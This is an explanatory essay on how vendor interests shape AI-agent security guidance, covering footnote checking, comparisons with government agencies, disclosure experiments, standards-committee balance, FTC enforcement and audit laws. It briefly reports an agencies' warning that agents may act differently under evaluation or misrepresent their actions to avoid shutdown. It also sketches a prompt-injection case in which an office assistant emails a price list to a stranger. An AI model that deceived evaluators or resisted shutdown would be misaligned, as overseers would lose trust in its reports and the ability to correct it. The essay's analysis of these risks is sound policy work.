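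The most useful footnote to check is the one on MCP's weaknesses. The Forum writes that the security of its controls depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone", and cites the NSA. The NSA does ask for rigorous implementation, but it also asks for clearer specifications and writes that the current one "falls short on key security and privacy protections". Under that specification, authorisation is optional, and there are no required rules for replacing or cancelling the tokens that give an agent access. The Forum's sentence is accurate but omits most of the criticism that concerns the protocol's writers rather than its users.

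Other companies have gone further in reinterpreting the same document. The NSA wrote that MCP's spread had outpaced "the development of its security model". Johnson (2026), in *The NSA Just Confirmed Enterprise Deployments are Outpacing Their Own Security*, a post for the data-connection company CData, reports the core finding as adoption outpacing "the security discipline needed to deploy it well". That version turns a flaw in the protocol into a lack of skill among its users, and the post then explains how to deploy MCP securely.

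A vendor can also give its advice authority by citing agreement among several sources. *5 Principles for Securing AI Agents (Based on Frontier Lab Consensus)* (Wang, Chandrasekar and Kurupati, 2026), a post for the guardrail seller Straiker, presents its advice as agreed among the leading AI labs and says they built their frameworks independently. All five companies it names belong to the Forum, whose brief draws on discussions among members' security experts. Their agreement may well be sincere, but it shouldn't count as five separate opinions.

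The footnotes in the Forum's brief are adequate evidence of what its members do, but readers will need outside tests to know whether those practices work.

### Someone with the opposite interest

The last step takes the most work, but it can correct mistakes made in the earlier ones. When Elastic and Anthropic both told NIST that defences inside the model weren't enough, their agreement was persuasive because they gain from opposite conclusions.

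The six cyber defence agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, are a good comparison for the Frontier Model Forum because they take the blame for break-ins and earn nothing from sales. The agencies and the Forum agree on sandboxing, narrow access, monitoring and approval for serious actions, but disagree on what to do when security makes an agent less useful. The Forum wants deployers to weigh security against usefulness. The agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, and want agents to stop and ask a person by default when a situation is uncertain. They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, which matters to deployers who rely on a developer's test results.

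Part of this difference comes from the intended readers, because the agencies wrote for critical infrastructure as well as ordinary companies. A second comparison, with buyers, helps show how much. Banks buy agents and need to know what they are getting. *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that two banking associations asked NIST for a kind of "nutrition label", a standard set of facts for checking a supplier, with more detail where the risk is higher. The Forum assigns developers no duty to provide these facts. On regulation, though, the banks wanted voluntary guidance, as the AI companies did. Two authors can have opposite interests on one question and the same interest on the next, so the reader has to choose a comparison for each question.

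Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) provides a third view, which concentrates on reliability. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it argues that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day fails about once a day. The Forum lists reliability only as an open research question and sets no target.

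The comparison supports the brief's choice of controls but not its relaxed guidance on when to use an agent. A company could safely start following the advice on restricting agents today, but it would need other sources on its supplier's obligations and on several of the ways an agent can fail.

### When independence is the product

Three weeks after the Forum's brief, the email security firm Abnormal published a short post on biased security advice, *Who Security Recommendations Are Actually Serving*. In it, Saxena (2026) argues that a vendor that owns a platform's default settings, and benefits when customers adopt its controls, shouldn't be "the only voice" on whether the platform is safe. She accepts that such advice is "often technically correct" but thinks it drifts towards whatever is easiest to show inside the product. The post concerns security settings in general, not only those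 for agents.

| Step | The Forum's brief | Abnormal's post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Sales and funding | Clear interest, not stated in the brief | Clear interest, with the company's name on it |
| 2. Product names removed | Stands, apart from one sentence on MCP | The warning stands, but the case for Abnormal doesn't |
| 3. Risks of the author's product | Several missing | None mentioned |
| 4. Who bears the cost | Deployers get most of the checkable work | The customer pays for a second product, which the post doesn't discuss |
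| 5. Statements against interest | Several | One, which she doesn't apply to Abnormal |
| 6. Evidence | Shows what exists, not how well it works | None |
| 7. Opposite interest | Agencies agree on controls, but are more cautious about use | Microsoft also warns about bad settings, so the problem is real |

Saxena's warning about platform vendors is sound, and it matches what happened when Microsoft told customers to fix over-broad sharing instead of changing the defaults itself. But the warning shows only that a customer needs a second opinion, which a government checklist or an auditor could provide. She instead defines the best recommendations as those "grounded in observed attack behavior" and writes that Abnormal follows this pattern, on a page that ends with a button for requesting a demonstration.

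Her one example doesn't show that the second opinion is better. A rule in someone's mailbox forwards messages to an outside domain. The platform vendor's tool flags the rule because it breaks a policy, and an independent system flags it because it resembles known thefts. She gives no case in which the platform's tool missed an attack and the independent system caught it, though the customer might learn more from the second alarm. She also doesn't mention that an administrator could block forwarding to outside domains, which would leave nothing to detect.

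Abnormal is independent of the platform's maker, but it has a stake in the market for detection, and its independence is its selling point. Microsoft can bundle security tools with email, so a smaller company has to give customers a reason to pay again, and "you can't trust the platform to check itself" is a good one. That argument would help sell Abnormal's product whether or not the product caught anything extra. Saxena writes that better data "does not resolve the question of whose interests they serve", and that question applies to her employer's recommendations too.

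The post gives no evidence and doesn't mention its own risks, but it is only a two-minute read, so these omissions suggest bias less strongly than they would in a long guide. A customer could settle the question by asking Abnormal when it last told a customer that a free platform setting was enough.

### Acting on advice that is interested but sound

It is better to judge each recommendation separately, because rejecting a whole guide over its author's interest would discard a lot of good advice, including most of the Forum's. If a control still makes sense with the product's name removed, and an author with the opposite interest also recommends it, the reader can adopt it without working out the first author's motive.

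The reader can then put the recommendations in their own order. The owner of the office assistant might take approved recipients from the Forum's brief and put it first, since it costs little and she can undo it. She might take the stop-and-ask default from the six agencies, because the Forum leaves defaults out. Where she is assigned work in the guide that her supplier could do more cheaply, she can ask the supplier to do it, or at least to put in writing the default settings, who has tested the agent, and what the tests didn't cover. The supplier will find this awkward to refuse if it has endorsed "shared responsibility".

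A practitioner should consider free controls before paid ones, because the free ones change what the paid ones are worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that she expects leaks through the assistant to cost $200,000 a year, and a vendor offers a monitor for $40,000 a year that would prevent half of that loss. The monitor would save $100,000, or $80,000 if the vendor has exaggerated the benefit by a quarter, so it is worth buying either way. But if a free list of approved recipients first cuts the expected loss to $50,000, the monitor saves at most $25,000, which is less than its price. In this example, the vendor's exaggeration doesn't change the decision, but a guide that leaves out the free control costs her at least $15,000 a year.

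## What regulators and standards bodies can require

A practitioner can skip a recommendation she thinks is wrong, unless a court, a customer or an insurer expects her to follow it. Wallsten and Oh Lam predict that practitioners will come to face this expectation for whatever NIST publishes on agents, even if NIST calls it voluntary. This has already happened with NIST's advice on other subjects. The US Defense Department requires suppliers, by contract, to follow NIST's guidelines on protecting sensitive government information. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including NIST's.

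The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* now creates a similar route for AI. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Act doesn't specify who must take part in the consensus. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs could plausibly count, in which case the regulated companies would be helping to write the practices the Act refers to.

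GoDaddy could gain from this through its proposal on agent identity. Suppose NIST recommended, as GoDaddy proposed, that every agent have a credential tied to a domain name. Suppose a company's office assistant then followed a planted instruction and emailed the company's price list to a stranger. If a supplier sued over the leak, its lawyer would ask why the assistant had no credential. The supplier would generally also have to show that a credential would have prevented the leak, but an assistant with one would have followed the same instruction.

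An insurer's questionnaire has no such step. A company that deleted the assistant's "send" function but never bought a credential would fail the question, while one with a credential and no other limits would pass. GoDaddy would gain customers either way, and its rivals would have to build around its design. NIST could reduce this advantage by asking for a result, such as a log that shows which agent acted and for whom, and leaving the design open. But an insurer can check for a credential much more easily than it can check whether a log is reliable.

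### Disclosure of funding and affiliation

The simplest rule would require each guide to list who paid for it, where its authors worked, and which of the recommended controls their employers sell. American drug companies must already report their payments to doctors, and medical journals ask authors to declare their interests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks endorsers to disclose connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of what they say. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief on agents that favour their makers over their users, discusses the FTC rule.

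The advertising rule probably covers a consultant who recommends a client's guardrail without mentioning the fee. It doesn't require any further disclosure in Okta's blueprint, which already has Okta's name on it. Under a broader rule, the Frontier Model Forum's June brief would have had to disclose who sits on the Forum's board, but not which risks the brief left out.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have alternatives if they dislike what they learn. They don't test this, but researchers in psychology and medicine have run experiments on similar questions.

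In a 2005 study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when they did not disclose this incentive and about $24 when they had to, perhaps because they felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little to offset the increase, so disclosure left them worse off.

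Doctors reacted more strongly in a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, in which 269 American physicians read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. But they marked down rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones. In a 2019 trial at an emergency medicine journal, John and colleagues showed authors' declarations of interest to some peer reviewers but not others. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the two groups gave about the same ratings.

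None of these experiments involved security advice, and their results were mixed. Readers may ignore a disclosure or use it to dismiss good work. If security staff behaved like the physicians, a line about Cognition's products could lead them to reject its sound argument about shared kernels. Disclosure is probably more useful to people who compare many documents, such as regulators and journalists, because they can't measure product match or the make-up of a committee without knowing who works where.

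### Limits on one interest's share

Some standards bodies limit how much of a committee any one interest can fill. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write US standards. Under its traditional criteria for balance, no interest category may have more than a third of the members when the standard concerns safety, or a majority when it doesn't (ANSI, 2021). ANSI can also ask an organisation for evidence that it tried to recruit the groups it lacks.

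The 20 leaders and reviewers of OWASP's agentic Top 10 make a convenient example, although these limits don't apply to OWASP's lists because the lists aren't American National Standards.

| Who counts as a seller | Sellers out of 20 | At most one-third? | Less than a majority? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that mainly secure agents | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| All companies that sell agent-security products | 7 | No | Yes |
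| Those companies, Oracle and the three unclear employers | 11 | No | No |

Whoever defines the categories can therefore decide the outcome. If identity firms, monitoring firms and sandbox makers counted as three separate interests, each could take a third of the seats. The committee would then meet the balance requirement with no buyers on it, and could recommend all three products. A useful rule for agent security would group everyone who sells agents or controls for them in one category and reserve seats for organisations that only use them.

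US advisory-committee law is looser and sets no maximum share. Since 1972, it has required federal agencies' advisory committees to have a membership that is fairly balanced in its points of view and to hold most meetings open to the public. The law would probably apply if NIST appointed a standing panel to recommend an identity standard, but it doesn't cover comments that companies submit on their own, which is how vendors tried to influence NIST in March.

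### Balance in practice: the European committee

The European Union's AI Act gives unusual power to JTC 21, a standards committee that belongs to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 writes the Act's harmonised standards, and a company that follows one of them is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

These standards could matter for agents even though the Act has no legal category for agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that the planned cybersecurity standard bears on where software should enforce limits on an agent's privileges. Perplexity argued to NIST that fixed code outside the model should enforce them. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, most of the drafts were still confidential, so outsiders couldn't check which approach the committee preferred.

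EU law calls for small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests to be represented in standards-setting, and the EU funds one organisation for each. Together, these organisations receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects, not just AI. But they have no vote on the drafts. National standards bodies vote, and companies can join those bodies.

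The committee doesn't publish its membership, but the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

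The group's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has an interest in the result, but it explains its method and admits that the list is incomplete. It sees no reason why some kinds of member would have been more likely than others to mention the committee online, but this is doubtful because consultants advertise their experience to find clients.

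The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57 of them. Corporations and consultancies would then account for between 39% of the experts, if none of the 57 came from that group, and 68%, if all of them did.

In that reply, the European Commission accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. Thirteen months later, it gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

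The membership may have changed between the two claims. The claims could also describe nearly the same people, depending on how consultants are classified. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample counted as independents, the non-corporate share would rise from 45% to 62%. The Commission didn't explain who the independents were or how many experts answered. It said the results were on a platform that requires a login and that lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Europe therefore couldn't apply ANSI's limits to this committee without first finding out who employs its experts.

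Even a reliable count would miss some kinds of influence. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised similar points and turned out to have the same manager. Another, active in a national committee, said that at most five people write the standards. These accounts are hard to check, but they suggest that limits should cover individual companies as well as categories, and should apply to drafting as well as attendance.

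A better-documented dispute concerned quality management. According to an expert quoted by the campaign group, large American companies pushed the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing its European counterpart. The Commission judged the international standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to an organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission's review therefore acted as a check, regardless of the committee's makeup. Small businesses' representatives also lead the working group responsible for this topic, so industry's numbers didn't give it every important position.

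The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. The committee fell behind on other standards too, so CEN and CENELEC arranged to publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a successful public consultation vote, without the second, formal vote that normally follows. A long dispute over one standard can therefore contribute to lighter scrutiny of others.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. Her conclusions appear in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), dated 25 November. She found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of finished standards to be meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, which she can't compel it to do.

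### Conflict-of-interest rules

The campaign group had wanted the committee to follow the rules that the European Commission sets for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise. That would be a serious loss, since vendors' employees have much of the expertise in agent security.

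Medicine has a less drastic solution. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government, published standards for panels that write clinical guidelines. Candidates should declare their interests before joining. Those with conflicts may take part if the panel needs them, but they should be a minority, and none should chair it. Members should sell investments in companies that the guideline could affect and take no part in those companies' marketing. Funders should have no role in writing the guideline.

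Under these rules, all seven people from security vendors could have stayed among the agentic list's 20 leaders and reviewers, because seven is a minority. Keren Katz, who worked for Tenable, could not have been one of its two leaders. The ban on marketing would have changed more, since vendors' employees often help write OWASP's lists and then promote them in their employers' blog posts.

These rules are also voluntary, and they mainly address financial conflicts. A panel of monitoring specialists with no financial ties could still put monitoring first, just as radiologists may sincerely favour screening. A chair without financial ties is also probably harder to find in agent security than in medicine, where a society can usually find one among thousands of doctors. Agent security is a much younger field, and many of its academics work with AI companies or hope to. Where no unconflicted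 expert is available, a large customer such as a bank could supply the chair. A bank has interests too, but one of them is to avoid paying for controls it doesn't need.

### Proof for security claims

Consumer-protection law can deal with some of the vendors' factual claims. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it. Genasci Smith and colleagues list three AI companies the FTC pursued in 2024, including DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do.

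A 2025 case against Workado is closer to the problem with guardrails. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the developers had trained it mainly to classify academic writing and that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. A guardrail seller could face a similar allegation if its product, like the free detector PIGuard, did far better on text resembling its training data than on the text an agent reads. This law can also benefit business customers. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv over its claims about weapon scanners, many of which it had sold to schools.

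The law works best on numerical claims. It can do little about unfalsifiable claims of the kind Herley described, such as "every agent needs runtime monitoring", or about a guide that never mentions deleting the "send" function. Strict enforcement might push sellers towards vaguer marketing. A regulator could counter this by requiring sellers who call a control essential to publish its detection rate, its false alarms and the source of the test cases. The antivirus industry's draft testing rules set similar expectations for testers.

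Requiring evidence is harder on small firms because producing it costs money. A startup may not be able to afford an outside test of each new version, and a large rival could use the requirement against it. Public test collections would lower the cost, although developers could train their products on them.

### Independent audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers of the most powerful models to hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares this with existing audit duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

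The Illinois General Assembly included several protections against a friendly auditor:

- neither side may have a financial interest in the other;
- payment can't depend on the results;
- the auditor sees unredacted versions of what the developer has published;
- the report names the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting to the developer could serve as its auditor. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which was Anderson's objection to the Common Criteria.

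The developer also decides what to redact, within legal limits. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The public will at least get a redacted copy and a summary, which is more than most agent developers publish about outside tests today.

These audits will do little to check guidance on agents. The auditor examines whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, which concerns catastrophic risks, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An office assistant that leaks a price list falls far below that threshold, and companies that sell only guardrails or identity products aren't covered. The revenue limit spares small developers the expense of an audit. An audit might still expose a gap between advice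 and practice, for instance if a developer told its customers to isolate their agents but hadn't properly isolated its own.

Other governments are considering stronger versions. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the auditors, though developers would still hire them. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

Pollution auditing offers good evidence that it matters who picks the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and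 the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging an AI developer's safety framework, and only a few organisations are currently qualified to judge one, so random assignment would have few auditors to choose from.
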